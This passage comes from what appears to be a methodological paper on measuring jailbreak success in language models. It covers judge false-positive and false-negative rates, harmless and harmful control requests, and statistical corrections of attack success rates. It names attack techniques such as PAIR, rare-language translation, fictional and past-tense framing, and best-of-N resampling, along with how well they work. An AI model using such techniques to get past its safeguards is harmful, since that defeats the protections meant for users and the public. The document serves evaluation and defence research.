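| **1%** | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| **3%** | 3.0% | 14.1% | 26.3% | 78.2% |
| **4.8%** | 4.8% | 21.8% | 38.9% | 91.5% |

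A set of 100 single-attempt controls is too small to rule out an FPR of 3%, even when the judge makes no errors on it. As the 3% row shows, that FPR would produce an ASR of 78% with 50 attempts per request, even if every attempt failed.

The last row uses the FPR of the GPT-4 judge in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. The published percentages are consistent with 3 errors among 62 failures, which gives a 95% interval for the FPR of 1% to 13.5%. Even at 1%, 50 attempts per request would produce a false success on about 40% of requests.

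A single attempt can be misleading. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with unchanged requests, the word list reported no successes after one attempt per request and 50 out of 50 after 100 attempts. The first result was compatible with a pass rate of up to 5.8% per response, and at that rate more than 99% of requests would pass within 100 attempts. (Some of these passes were real successes, so 5.8% is not a bound on the FPR alone.)

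The independence assumption strongly affects the result. Suppose the judge's average FPR is 1%, but all its errors come from a tenth of the requests, on which it wrongly passes 10% of responses. After 50 attempts per request, it will have wrongly passed at least one response for nearly all of that tenth and for none of the others, so the total is about 10% of requests. The formula predicts 39.5%. For a given average FPR, uneven error rates across requests always lower the total.

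Adaptive attacks can have the opposite effect. If an attack revises its prompt after each verdict, it may move towards responses that the judge gets wrong, which raises the FPR from one attempt to the next. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges against human labels, found that sampling many responses accumulates false successes in practice.

Researchers can avoid assuming that errors are independent by giving each control request as many attempts as the attack gets. The share of control requests with at least one false success then estimates the attack's false success rate directly. To show that this rate is below 5% for a 50-attempt attack, they would need 59 control requests with no false success, or 2,950 responses. With one attempt per control, they would need to show an FPR of about 0.1% or less, which takes about 2,900 controls with no false success. The number of responses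 is almost the same, but the single-attempt method works only if errors are independent.

### Controls have to include the selection step

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) make a more general version of this argument in *Phantom Evidence*. They want researchers to measure how often a convincing result appears when the claimed effect is absent, because some scientific results look convincing whether or not they are true. They warn against shallow controls, which remove the effect but skip the later steps of the analysis. In their main numerical example, a single analysis has a 2% chance of looking convincing by accident. Trying 20 analyses and reporting the best raises the chance to about 33%, but a shallow control would still show 2%.

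Jailbreak studies have selection steps too. The rare-language attack in Nguyen and colleagues' study translates each request into four languages, and for the trained classifier, a separate scoring model selects which of the four answers to submit. A full control would translate the promotion-letter request into all four languages and use the same scoring model, because that model may tend to select the responses that mislead the judge. A shallow control, which translates the request into one language and judges that answer, would miss this effect.

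Attacks that stop early need extra care. In PAIR, one model keeps rewriting the prompt until a judge reports success or the attempts run out. Nguyen and colleagues allowed it up to nine responses per request. On a harmless request, the target model will probably comply at once, and the attack may stop after one response. The final judge would then have one chance to make an error on the control, but nine on a difficult harmful request. Researchers could turn off early stopping for the controls, or record how many responses each harmful request used and give its matching control the same number.

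### Why resending the plain request is a baseline

Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment with repeated requests looks like a negative control because it uses no attack. They sent each unchanged request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0 and got a success rate of 83%. That is close to the 88% that an earlier study, using a different judge, reported for its best attack on the same model. The earlier study got 31% when it sent each unchanged request once.

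But the true success rate here is above zero. A model that usually refuses a harmful request may comply on the thirtieth attempt, and then the judge is right to report a success. The 83% therefore includes real compliance, judge errors, and answers to requests that weren't harmful. In a similar experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, about 21 of the 50 requests led to a real success, by one researcher's informal estimate.

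Resending the request gives a baseline for the attack by showing how much of its ASR researchers could get just by asking again. A negative control shows how much they could get with no harmful help at all. A study needs both, because an attack can beat the baseline simply by misleading the judge more often. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that anyone who reports the best of many attempts should show that their attack clearly outperforms repeated sampling. Nguyen and colleagues recommend matching the number of attempts, so if an attack gets five answers per request, researchers should test the plain request with five attempts as well as with one.

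The baseline also needs suitable sampling settings. In another experiment, with 100 requests and the larger Llama 2 13B Chat, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the single-attempt ASR stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. As an extreme example, if 20 requests always succeed and 80 never do, the ASR is 20% after any number of attempts, but if all 100 succeed a fifth of the time, it rises from 20% after one attempt to almost 100% after 49.

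### Fixing the decision rule in advance

If researchers decide what a control result means after seeing it, they can explain away an inconvenient one. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) shows the benefits and drawbacks of fixing a rule in advance. Opoku and Banahene tested whether language models score higher on the published wording of benchmark questions than on rewritten versions, which could mean that the models had seen the questions in training. Because rewriting alone can make a question harder, they also wrote new questions that had never been public and measured the score gap between two wordings of those as a negative control.

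Before querying any models, Opoku and Banahene set two conditions for reporting an advantage. The interval for the main gap had to exclude zero, and so did a wider interval that allowed for the control gap, its uncertainty, and a further two-point mismatch between the control questions and the real ones. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark met both conditions. In one of them, the control gap was −8.8 points, measured on only 40 questions. If they had treated that figure as exact, they would have had a positive finding that came entirely from noise in the control.

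The rule also rarely detected real effects. In simulations with a true advantage of ten points, the main interval alone detected it in 96% of audits on one benchmark and 100% on the other, while the full rule detected it in 5% and 11%. The small control sets (60 and 40 questions, compared with 200 in the main sample) explain only part of this loss. Opoku and Banahene recommend a control set at least as large as the main one, but in their simulations 200 control questions raised the detection rates only to 13% and 36%.

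A jailbreak study could use a rule like this, with 5% as the highest acceptable control rate:

- **Pass:** the 95% upper bound on the control rate is below 5%.
- **Fail:** the 95% lower bound is above 5%. The researchers don't rank this attack until people have labelled a sample of its real responses.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else. The researchers run more controls, up to a limit they have also set in advance.

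With 100 controls, the judge passes if it makes at most one error and fails if it makes ten or more. Even a judge with a true FPR of 2%, well under the 5% limit, passes only about 40% of the time. With 300 controls, up to eight errors are allowed, and the same judge passes about 85% of the time. The 5% limit is arbitrary, and a sensible value depends on the claim. An FPR of 5% hardly matters if two attacks differ by 50 points, but it could reverse their ranking if they differ by three.

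The rule should cover positive controls too. For one such control, Opoku and Banahene trained a model on benchmark questions to test whether their audit would detect it. The training appeared to work, since the model's error on the training data fell steeply. But they had also required accuracy on the trained questions to rise by at least five points relative to untrained ones, and it fell by 22. The training had taught the model to favour the first answer option, which the scoring method didn't reward. Without the numerical requirement, they might have concluded that the audit had missed a real effect. A jailbreak study could similarly require the judge to correctly identify, say, 90 of 100 known successes before anyone interprets its control rate.

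### When the real effect gets into the control

A dispute about scientific publishing shows how a control can overstate a bias. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, defend their earlier finding that researchers publish more after they start using language models. They had dated each researcher's first use to the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet objected that this method can produce a rise by itself, because the month before the first flag can't contain a flagged paper and so tends to have few papers. As a placebo, Renault and colleagues flagged papers at random, and output appeared to rise after those flags too.

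Kusumegi and colleagues reply that the placebo wasn't free of the real effect. A random flag is more likely to land on someone who publishes a lot. If language models do raise output, random flags will tend to pick out people who use the models, around the time their output rises. People the detector had identified as users were 1.3 to 1.5 times as common in the placebo group as expected by chance, so some of the placebo's rise could be the real effect.

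The size of the artefact also depends on how many papers get a flag, and the critics' placebos used different rates from the detector. When Kusumegi and colleagues matched the rates and used the looser of their two detection thresholds, output after the first flag, relative to the month before it, was about 13% higher in the real data than in the placebo. They are defending their own work, and they don't claim that the association is causal. They also ran their other analyses on data from before ChatGPT, which is a cleaner control because there was hardly any effect to contaminate the result, and found no rise.

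In a jailbreak evaluation, the equivalent mistake is a control response that actually contains harmful help. Suppose the judge has an FPR of 3% and a TPR of 85%, and the attack makes the target model write something harmful in 5 of 100 control responses. The expected control rate is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 85%, or about 7%. Anyone who took that as the judge's FPR would think it was more than twice its true value. Reading the seven or so flagged responses would show that the judge was right about roughly four of them. The people reading them shouldn't know which attack produced each response, because their expectations could affect what they count as harmful.

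### Reading the control rates

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target model and attack, and control rates should be reported the same way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge accuracy depends on the combination of model and attack, so an average could hide a serious problem with one attack. Each control rate should come with the number of control requests, the number of attempts, an interval, and the request that the judge saw. Kamitani and Shirakawa similarly argue that any false positive rate means little unless the reader knows what kind of control produced it.

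Suppose a study tests two attacks on one model, with 100 harmful requests and 100 matched controls for each:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| **ASR on harmful requests** | 40% | 46% |
| **Control rate without the attack** | 2% | 2% |
| **Control rate under the attack** | 3% | 18% |

Attack B's ASR is 6 points higher than A's, but its control rate is 15 points higher, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 23. The judge rarely mislabels plain responses, so something about B's responses is probably causing the errors. The study doesn't support ranking B above A, but it doesn't show that A is better either, because B's failures on harmful requests may look different from its answers to harmless ones. Correcting the success rates would take further assumptions about how similar the two sets of responses are.

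If both attacks had control rates of 18%, the ranking would be more believable, although both ASRs would probably be too high. If attack B had an ASR of 20% and a control rate of 18%, it might hardly work, since a judge with an FPR of 18% would report almost as many successes even if every attempt failed. If both control rates were close to zero, the researchers would still need to check that the model had answered most of the harmless requests.

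## Using control results to correct a success rate

Researchers can also use a control rate to estimate the true success rate itself, by solving the error equation for α. Subtracting the FPR from both sides gives:

ASR − FPR = α × (TPR − FPR)

Dividing by the bracket then gives:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from disease screening. Rogan and Gladen (1978) gave it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, where they showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend statistical corrections for jailbreak studies in which a judge's error rates differ between models or attacks. No published jailbreak study seems to have used harmless controls to estimate the false positive rate for such a correction.

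### Two attacks, corrected

In this invented example, two attacks run on the same target model with the same judge. The control rate is the estimate of the FPR, and the TPR comes from positive controls.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| **ASR** | 30% | 38% |
| **Control rate** | 4% | 15% |
| **TPR** | 90% | 90% |
| **Corrected rate** | 30.2% | 30.7% |

For A, the corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.04) ÷ (0.90 − 0.04) = 0.26 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.302. For B, it is 0.23 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.307. The correction shrinks the 8-point gap in ASR to about half a point, so the judge's extra false successes on B could explain almost all of the original gap.

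Correction barely changes A's rate because its false successes and missed successes nearly cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a raw rate is too high when α is below FPR ÷ (FPR + miss rate) and too low when α is above it. This threshold is 28.6% for A and 60% for B. Correction can therefore raise a success rate. *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports an average ASR of 70.6% and a corrected figure of about 70%, but its stated error rates (12% false positives and 15% misses) give a corrected figure of 80%.

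The corrected rate depends on the TPR, which harmless controls don't measure. If the judge detects only 70% of true successes under B, B's corrected rate is 41.8%, again well above A's.

### If the control rate is the wrong error rate

The 4% for attack A comes from answers to harmless requests, but the formula uses the share of failed harmful attempts that the judge passes, which may be different. Suppose A's failures are mostly refusals that discuss weapons at length, and the judge wrongly passes 20% of these failures. A's corrected rate is then 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or 14.3%, less than half of the earlier estimate.

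The direction of this error is predictable. The corrected share of failures is:

1 − α = (TPR − ASR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

The FPR appears only in the denominator. Lowering it makes the denominator larger and the share of failures smaller. So whenever the ASR is below the TPR, an FPR that is too low leaves the corrected success rate too high, and an FPR that is too high leaves it too low. With the TPR still at 90%, the two attacks come out as follows:

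| FPR on failed harmful attempts | Attack A (ASR 30%) | Attack B (ASR 38%) |
|---|---|---|
| **4%** | 30.2% | 39.5% |
| **10%** | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| **15%** | 20.0% | 30.7% |
| **20%** | 14.3% | 25.7% |
| **30%** | 0% | 13.3% |

A researcher who knows the control rates only to within a few percentage points can use a table like this to find a range for each corrected rate. If the FPR is between 4% and 10% for A and between 10% and 20% for B, the corrected rate is between 25% and 30% for A and between 26% and 35% for B, so either could have the higher rate.

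The likely direction of the error also depends on the judge. Scrapbook controls will tend to understate the FPR of a classifier that reacts to dangerous subjects, so its corrected success rate will be too high. For a word list, they will overstate the FPR and make the corrected rate too low.

If an attack gets 50 tries at each request, the FPR in the formula should be the rate over all 50 tries. With an ASR of 60% and a TPR of 95%, both counted per request, using a per-response FPR of 1% gives a corrected rate of 62.8%. Over 50 independent tries, that FPR grows to 39.5%, which gives a corrected rate of 36.9%.

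### Impossible results

When the ASR is below the control rate, the corrected rate is negative. An ASR of 10% with B's error rates gives −6.7%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for epidemiologists, prints "<0" in such cases, with a note that the result is inconsistent with the assumed error rates.

Chance can make the corrected success rate slightly negative. If an attack never works and the controls match it perfectly, the ASR and the control rate have the same expected value, so the estimate will fall below zero about half the time. Researchers usually report zero instead. That is reasonable for one attack, but averaging many such estimates overstates the true average, because replacing negative estimates with zero removes only negative errors.

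A large negative value suggests that the error rates were measured on the wrong kind of response. The MLCommons judge's published error rates, which don't fit that benchmark's overall ASR, give a corrected rate of −42%. The formula can also return a rate above 100%. The word list in Wan and colleagues' data had an ASR of 6.5% and a TPR of 85.4%. If a researcher measured its FPR on full answers to harmless questions and got 95%, the corrected rate would be about 920%.

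In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues use these failures to narrow down unknown error rates. Researchers can try a range of plausible values and discard every combination that gives an impossible result. For attack A, this rules out any FPR above 30% if the judge does better than chance. A result between 0 and 100% is weaker evidence about the error rates, since the 30.2% and 14.3% results for attack A are both possible.

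### Sharing error rates between attacks

Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for every attack saves money, but this shared correction can never change a ranking, and it widens every gap. It subtracts the same amount from each ASR and divides the results by the same number, which is less than 1. For example, if attacks A and B are both corrected using their average control rate of 9.5%, their corrected rates are 25.5% and 35.4%, and the gap between them grows from 8 points to 9.9.

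The divisor, TPR − FPR, is called Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes successes and failures equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' results with one shared set of error rates biases the comparison if the judge's actual error rates differ between the models, and that this bias is proportional to 1/J. In a simulation where the true gap between the models was 5 points and J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave a less accurate estimate of the gap than the uncorrected rates did.

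Fiedler found the same problem in real data, from judges marking answers to exam questions. On biology questions, J was between 0.09 and 0.18 for one model and between 0.38 and 0.53 for the other, depending on the judge. One shared correction on these questions produced a clear advantage for the wrong model. Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model and an interval for the difference between the two values. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing a correction is safe, since a small sample can also produce one.

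Edwards and colleagues apply the estimator separately within each exposure group, which for jailbreaks means each combination of attack and target model. Harmless controls make this practical because researchers know in advance that the responses should be failures and mostly need to read the ones the judge flags.

### Multiplying the ASR by precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision. On one small model, the attack with the highest ASR before this correction had the lowest after it. That attack samples many responses to slightly altered prompts, so false successes accumulate.

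Precision equals TPR × α ÷ ASR, so multiplying by the ASR cancels the denominator:

ASR × precision = TPR × α

The corrected rate includes only the true successes that the judge caught. For attack B it is 27.6%, below the true rate of 30.7%, because the judge misses a tenth of the successes. If the judge missed 60% of them, the corrected rate would be 12.3%. The ranking of attacks can still be wrong if the judge misses a larger share of successes under one attack than another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* couldn't add the missed successes back, because people labelled only responses that an automatic judge had already marked as harmful.

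Precision also depends on how common true successes are in the labelled set:

precision = TPR × α ÷ (TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α))

B's judge has a precision of 85.7% if half the labelled responses are true successes and 40% if a tenth are, even though its error rates are the same in both cases. Multiplying B's ASR of 38% by these precisions gives 32.6% and 15.2%. Lee and colleagues ran simulations in which the true rate was 50% in the test data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. Estimators that rely on precision were biased whenever the two rates differed, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

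Precision scaling has one advantage over control rates. If people label a random sample of the attack's own flagged responses, they don't have to assume that harmless answers resemble failed harmful ones. To estimate how many successes the judge missed, they would also need to label a sample of the responses it rejected. Most of those are plain refusals, so the labelers would find few missed successes.

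### How uncertain a corrected rate is

A corrected rate inherits the sampling error of three measurements: the ASR from n harmful requests, the FPR from m₀ negative controls, and the TPR from m₁ positive controls. Lee and colleagues combine them in this approximate variance:

variance = [ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also make minor adjustments that help with small samples, such as adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each control set, and cut the interval off at 0 and 100%.

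With 100 items in each set of requests and controls, their method gives a corrected success rate of 19% to 42% for attack A and 16% to 45% for attack B. Either attack could be better by up to about 18 points. So the correction removes the evidence that B is better, but it is far from showing that the attacks are equally good. Ten times as many requests and controls would narrow the margin to about 6 points.

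When true successes are rare, most of the uncertainty can come from the negative controls, because (1 − α)² is close to 1. In an HIV testing example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive, and the corrected prevalence was 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the test's false positive rate, which an earlier study had estimated from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

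Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of controls. For a fairly accurate judge, the best ratio of negative to positive controls is roughly:

m₀ ÷ m₁ = (1/ASR − 1) × √(FPR ÷ miss rate)

For attack B, the ratio of negative to positive controls is 2.0, so 200 controls should include about 133 negative and 67 positive ones. For an attack with an ASR of 10% and A's error rates, the ratio is 5.7.

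The correction isn't always worthwhile. If people have to label the control responses anyway, they could label a sample of the real responses instead and skip the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be for the corrected estimate to be more precise than the human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, it must be right at least 87% of the time when the true success rate is 30%, and about 96% of the time when the true rate is 5%. None of the seven judges they tested on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough. Negative controls strengthen the case for using a judge because known failures take much less labelling, although people still have to label the positive controls.

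All of these intervals assume that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the controls as on the real responses. More controls only narrow the interval around the value the controls imply, so if A's true FPR is 20%, a study with 10,000 controls will still report 30.2%, with a very narrow interval. As a partial remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest splitting responses by a visible feature such as length, correcting each group with its own error rates, and combining the results. For jailbreaks, it would probably help more to split responses by whether they open with a refusal.

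### Testing the calibration on each attack

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, make the assumption of stable errors something researchers can test. They cite negative controls as a model for doing this, although their method uses labelled responses and no negative controls. It also keeps the judge's numerical score where the Rogan–Gladen estimator needs a yes or no:

1. Label a small sample of responses from a baseline system.
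2. Fit a curve that predicts the label from the judge's score and, in the recommended version, from the length of the response.
3. Apply the curve to all the responses from each system and average the predictions.
4. For each new system, label another 50 to 200 responses and check whether the average label differs from the average prediction.

If step 4 shows a clear difference, researchers either refit the curve for that system or decline to report a level for it. Landesberg and Narayan tried this with 4,961 prompts and five systems, using a strong language model to supply the labels and a much cheaper one as the judge. The curve from the baseline system remained accurate for three of the others, but it overestimated the quality of the fourth, which had been instructed to give confusing, unhelpful answers, by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that makes a target model produce fluent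 but useless text could mislead a jailbreak judge similarly.

In a separate comparison on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers, both methods' intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals were nine times as wide. J averaged only 0.41, and converting scores to yes-or-no verdicts had discarded information. The advantage of Landesberg and Narayan's method depended on labelled data that resembled the test data. When they changed the share of positive labels from about 50% to 30% or 70%, their estimate was off by 14 points, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within one point on average.

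A jailbreak study could use the StrongREJECT score, without the 0.5 threshold, as the judge's score. Step 4 would take the most work because the labels have to come from each attack's real responses. Eight attacks on three models would need between 1,200 and 4,800 labels. Passing the test shows only that the average is right, since overestimates on one kind of response can cancel underestimates on another. Landesberg and Narayan therefore suggest checking different score ranges separately when more depends on the result.

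### Calibration against many controls

Epidemiologists at OHDSI, an international network that studies health records, handle the problem of unrepresentative controls differently. According to Schuemie's *Method Validity*, they think nobody can know whether one control shares the biases of the real comparison, so they use 50 to 100 controls and assume that together these cover the relevant biases. A study of childhood illness and multiple sclerosis shows why using one control is risky. It had three negative controls (a broken arm, concussion and tonsillectomy), and two of them were significantly associated with the disease, so researchers who used only the third would have found no sign of bias.

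The researchers run the full analysis on every control and record the apparent effects, which would all be zero in an unbiased study apart from chance. They then fit a normal distribution to the biases, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, after allowing for the sampling error in each estimate. The real result is compared with that distribution:

z = (estimate − μ) ÷ √(σ² + standard error²)

For attacks A and B, the estimate would be the 8-point gap in ASR. Suppose each attack ran on 1,000 harmful requests, so the gap has a standard error of 2.1 points and looks significant (z = 3.8). The researchers also run both attacks on 50 sets of harmless requests. B's control rate is on average 6 points higher than A's, and the underlying gap has a standard deviation of 4 points across sets. Correcting for this gives z = (8 − 6) ÷ √(16 + 4.5), or 0.44, so the 8-point gap is no longer significant.

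The sets would have to provoke different errors, so a jailbreak study would need to vary their subject, format, length and kind of response. Schuemie warns against counting "ingrown nail" and "ingrown nail of foot" as two controls, and fifty rewordings of a scrapbook request would be just as redundant. Fifty sets of 100 requests come to 5,000 requests per attack. That is a lot of computation for one paper, but a shared benchmark could spread that computation over many papers.

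Even then, negative controls measure the bias only when the true effect is zero. A judge with an FPR of 15% adds 15 points to the ASR of an attack that never works, but only 10.5 points if the attack works 30% of the time, because there are fewer failures to misjudge. The judge also misses some real successes. Schuemie therefore also uses positive controls to calibrate confidence intervals, and makes them by adding simulated cases to negative controls. For example, if patients on a drug had 20 ingrown nails, adding 20 simulated ones doubles the risk, so the analysis should give a relative risk of 2.

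Researchers could do the same with a judge by replacing 30 of 100 control responses with known successes from the same attack. If the corrected rate is far from 30%, something in the procedure is wrong. The known successes should include subtle ones, because blatant ones may be unusually easy for the judge to detect.

### Pairing an exposure control with an outcome control

*A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes a design that uses a control exposure and a control outcome together and can estimate the size of the bias in the main result. In the paper's influenza example, the hidden factor is how actively people look after their health. Both the control exposure (annual check-ups) and the control outcome (hospitalisation for injury) reflect this factor.

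This example uses invented numbers and assumes linear relationships. Suppose that, among people with the same vaccination status, those who attend check-ups have 3 fewer influenza hospitalisations and 2 fewer injuries per 1,000. Check-ups cause neither difference, so the hidden factor must shift influenza hospitalisations 1.5 times as much as injuries. Now suppose that, among people with the same check-up habits, vaccinated people have 8 fewer influenza hospitalisations and 4 fewer injuries per 1,000. The hidden factor accounts for the 4 injuries, so it also accounts for 6 (1.5 × 4) of the 8 hospitalisations, which leaves 2 for the vaccine.

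This design doesn't carry over directly to a laboratory test of jailbreaks. It requires that the exposure have no effect on the control outcome, but an attack can change the judge's verdict on a harmless answer, and the control is meant to measure that change. The same ratio can still be useful if a sham attack replaces the check-ups.

Suppose plain requests have an ASR of 10% and a control rate of 4%. A sham raises the ASR by 4 points and the control rate by 5, so each extra point of control rate goes with 0.8 points of false ASR. At that ratio, attack B's 11-point rise in control rate implies 8.8 points of false ASR. Subtracting these from B's total ASR rise of 28 points leaves about 19 points.

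Researchers would have to assume that the sham's ratio also holds for the real attack. If the sham made the target model comply more often, they would count some real successes as false ones. The sham also has to change the control rate by a measurable amount. If it had raised the rate by 1 point instead of 5, and the sampling error were 2 points, the ratio would be meaningless.

The original design fits logs of real conversations better, because users there choose when to attack, and the hidden factor might be their persistence. The control outcome could be whether a user had obtained harmful help before the attack became public. The control exposure is harder to find. Some air pollution studies use later exposure, but Shi and colleagues note that this works only if the outcome doesn't influence later exposure. Someone whose attack succeeds this week will probably use it again next week,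 so future attacks would be a poor choice. Use of the same attack on another company's model might be better, if anyone could link the two sets of records.

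## What negative controls fail to catch

A negative control contains no real success, so it can't show how many successes a judge misses. A judge that rejected every response would pass every control. Its ASR and TPR would both be zero, so the correction formula would divide zero by zero.

### Harm that the judge misses

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) describes a judge that behaved this way. Bin Safi applied nine published attacks to 100 harmful requests and gave the resulting 900 prompts to Google's Gemma-3-12B. Eight judges each classified the 900 responses as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, classified none as compliance, while the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified 128 that way. Human readings of a small sample suggested an even higher compliance rate of 28.2% (95% confidence interval 18.8% to 40.8%), or about 250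 responses.

Llama-3.1-8B still agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of the responses, mainly because most were refusals. A judge that marked everything as a refusal would have agreed on 71.6%. Llama-3.1-8B also had no false positives by the reference judge's standard, since it passed none of the other 772 responses. Researchers who checked it only with negative controls would have had no reason to reject it and would have reported an ASR of zero.

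The judges' instructions may explain part of this. They define evasion as deflecting into forms such as fiction, role-play or a general overview without giving harmful detail, and several of the attacks use prompts designed to get harmful information in those forms. The small judges seem to have classified responses by their form. Bin Safi didn't test judges that only have to answer yes or no.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, did test yes-or-no judges, and some of them missed nearly as much. Gao ran four judges on 596 responses that people had already labelled, about 270 of them harmful. The paper gives each judge's precision and recall, from which the other figures in this table follow:

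| Judge | FPR | Recall | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HarmBench classifier** | 16.0% | 97.4% | 52.9% |
| **Phi-3.5-mini** | 12.6% | 64.8% | 36.2% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 0.9% | 17.4% | 8.4% |
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 0.6% | 5.9% | 3.0% |

The true success rate in this sample is about 45%. Ranking the four judges from lowest to highest FPR would put them in exactly the wrong order. Qwen2.5-3B has the lowest FPR and misses 94% of the successes, while the HarmBench classifier has the highest FPR and gives an ASR within eight points of the true rate. Gao didn't tune the instructions for the three language models, so better wording might raise their recall. The responses also come from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate their classifier, which may favour it.

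Misses can also distort a comparison between attacks. On responses from a different target model, Bin Safi's reference judge flagged 45 successes for an attack that puts requests in the past tense and 26 for one that presents them as fiction, out of 100 each. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger judge, flagged 40 of the 45 but only 2 of the 26, which would make fictional framing look almost ineffective. Even a word list, which usually overcounts successes, can miss all of them under one attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case where a word list gave a persuasion attack an ASR of zero on every model, while another judge gave it as much as 43% on some.

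Tests of current models have the same problem. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models including Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 for the research organisation FAR.AI. Their judge had an FPR of only 2.3%, but it missed 23.6% of true successes, with miss rates ranging from 11.4% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology. They call an attack universal if its ASR is above 75% in at least one field. If the judge missed 33% of successes under every attack, an attack that worked on every biology request would have an expected measured ASR of 67%, below the threshold. However, they found ten universal attacks for biology on an older model, Grok 4.3, so the miss rate is probably lower for some attacks.

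A judge that flags responses less readily makes fewer false positives but usually misses more harmful responses. Maple and colleagues tuned the MLCommons judge to flag more readily and accepted a high false positive rate, because they consider missed harm the more serious error for safety. A developer who tuned a judge on negative controls alone would make it flag less readily.

### Positive controls as a remedy

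To measure what a judge misses, researchers need positive controls. The share that the judge accepts is an estimate of its TPR.

Well-defended models rarely give harmful answers, so it can be hard to find enough of them. Souly and colleagues found that few of their 17 attacks worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 2, so they added Dolphin, a version of the model Mixtral without its safety training, which often gives detailed harmful answers.

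If Souly and colleagues had tested their nine judges only on harmless responses, OpenAI's moderation filter would have looked like the best judge. It gave responses that people had rated completely harmless an average score of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest of the nine. But on responses that people had rated at least partly harmful, its average error was 0.761, the highest of the nine.

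Researchers should run both negative and positive controls whenever they change a judge's instructions. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) shows why, although it concerns checking documents rather than jailbreaks. The study planted faults in documents and paired them with harmless decoys. It also gave the judges a record about the documents, and when the record had gaps, the judges missed faults that they had caught from the text alone. After a warning that the record was incomplete or less authoritative, three of the four judges caught most of these faults again. But they also returned to flagging the decoys about as often as they had without the record. The warning would have seemed to make these judges worse in a test with only decoys and better in a test with only planted faults.

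Positive controls also need to match the form of the attack's responses. Llama-3.3-70B recognised most successes under the past-tense attack and hardly any under fictional framing, so its accuracy on plain harmful instructions would be a poor guide to its accuracy on either. Gao found that adding harmless text around a harmful response could reverse most of the language models' correct verdicts. Running the attack on a model like Dolphin, which answers harmful requests, could produce suitable controls. Somebody would still have to read the answers, because the attack may have made them useless.

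The people who label these answers can make mistakes too. Gao tested two annotators on 12 responses already known to be harmful. One recognised all 12 and the other recognised 11. Even a perfect score on 12 items is compatible with a recall as low as 78%. The annotators later reviewed 80 harmful responses surrounded by harmless text and disagreed on five. In two of those five, one annotator missed the harm because the response opened with a refusal.

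Positive controls contain harmful help by definition, so they are risky to publish. Souly and colleagues limited the risk by choosing requests that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. But a judge that recognises answers to these requests may not recognise expert-level help with a weapon, and researchers are least able to share controls of that kind.

Bin Safi proposes an easier check that needs no labels: publishing how often the judge used each category. As a judge, Llama-3.1-8B labeled 720 responses as refusals, 180 as evasions and none as compliance, which should prompt somebody to read the evasions. If several judges have scored the same responses, researchers can also flag any judge that uses a category far less often than the others. This flagged the small judges but not Llama-3.3-70B, which missed nearly every success under fictional framing. It also can't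 be used in the same way on yes-or-no judges, because a low count of successes may mean that the attack failed.

### Failed attempts that sound harmful

Negative controls measure false positives, but they can still understate them. An attack often makes a model both more willing to answer and worse at answering. Souly and colleagues found evidence of this in two experiments. In one, they ran 37 attacks on Dolphin, which answers harmful requests even without an attack, so any drop in the quality of its answers had to come from the attack's effect on its abilities. In the other, they applied the attacks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to produce worse answers.

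A benign control, such as an exam question, can reproduce the drop in response quality but not the dangerous subject. A bad exam answer is obviously harmless, but a bad answer to a request for a weapon may confidently list materials and steps and still be useless, which Souly and colleagues call an empty jailbreak. A judge that goes by how a response sounds may therefore do well on the control and badly on empty jailbreaks.

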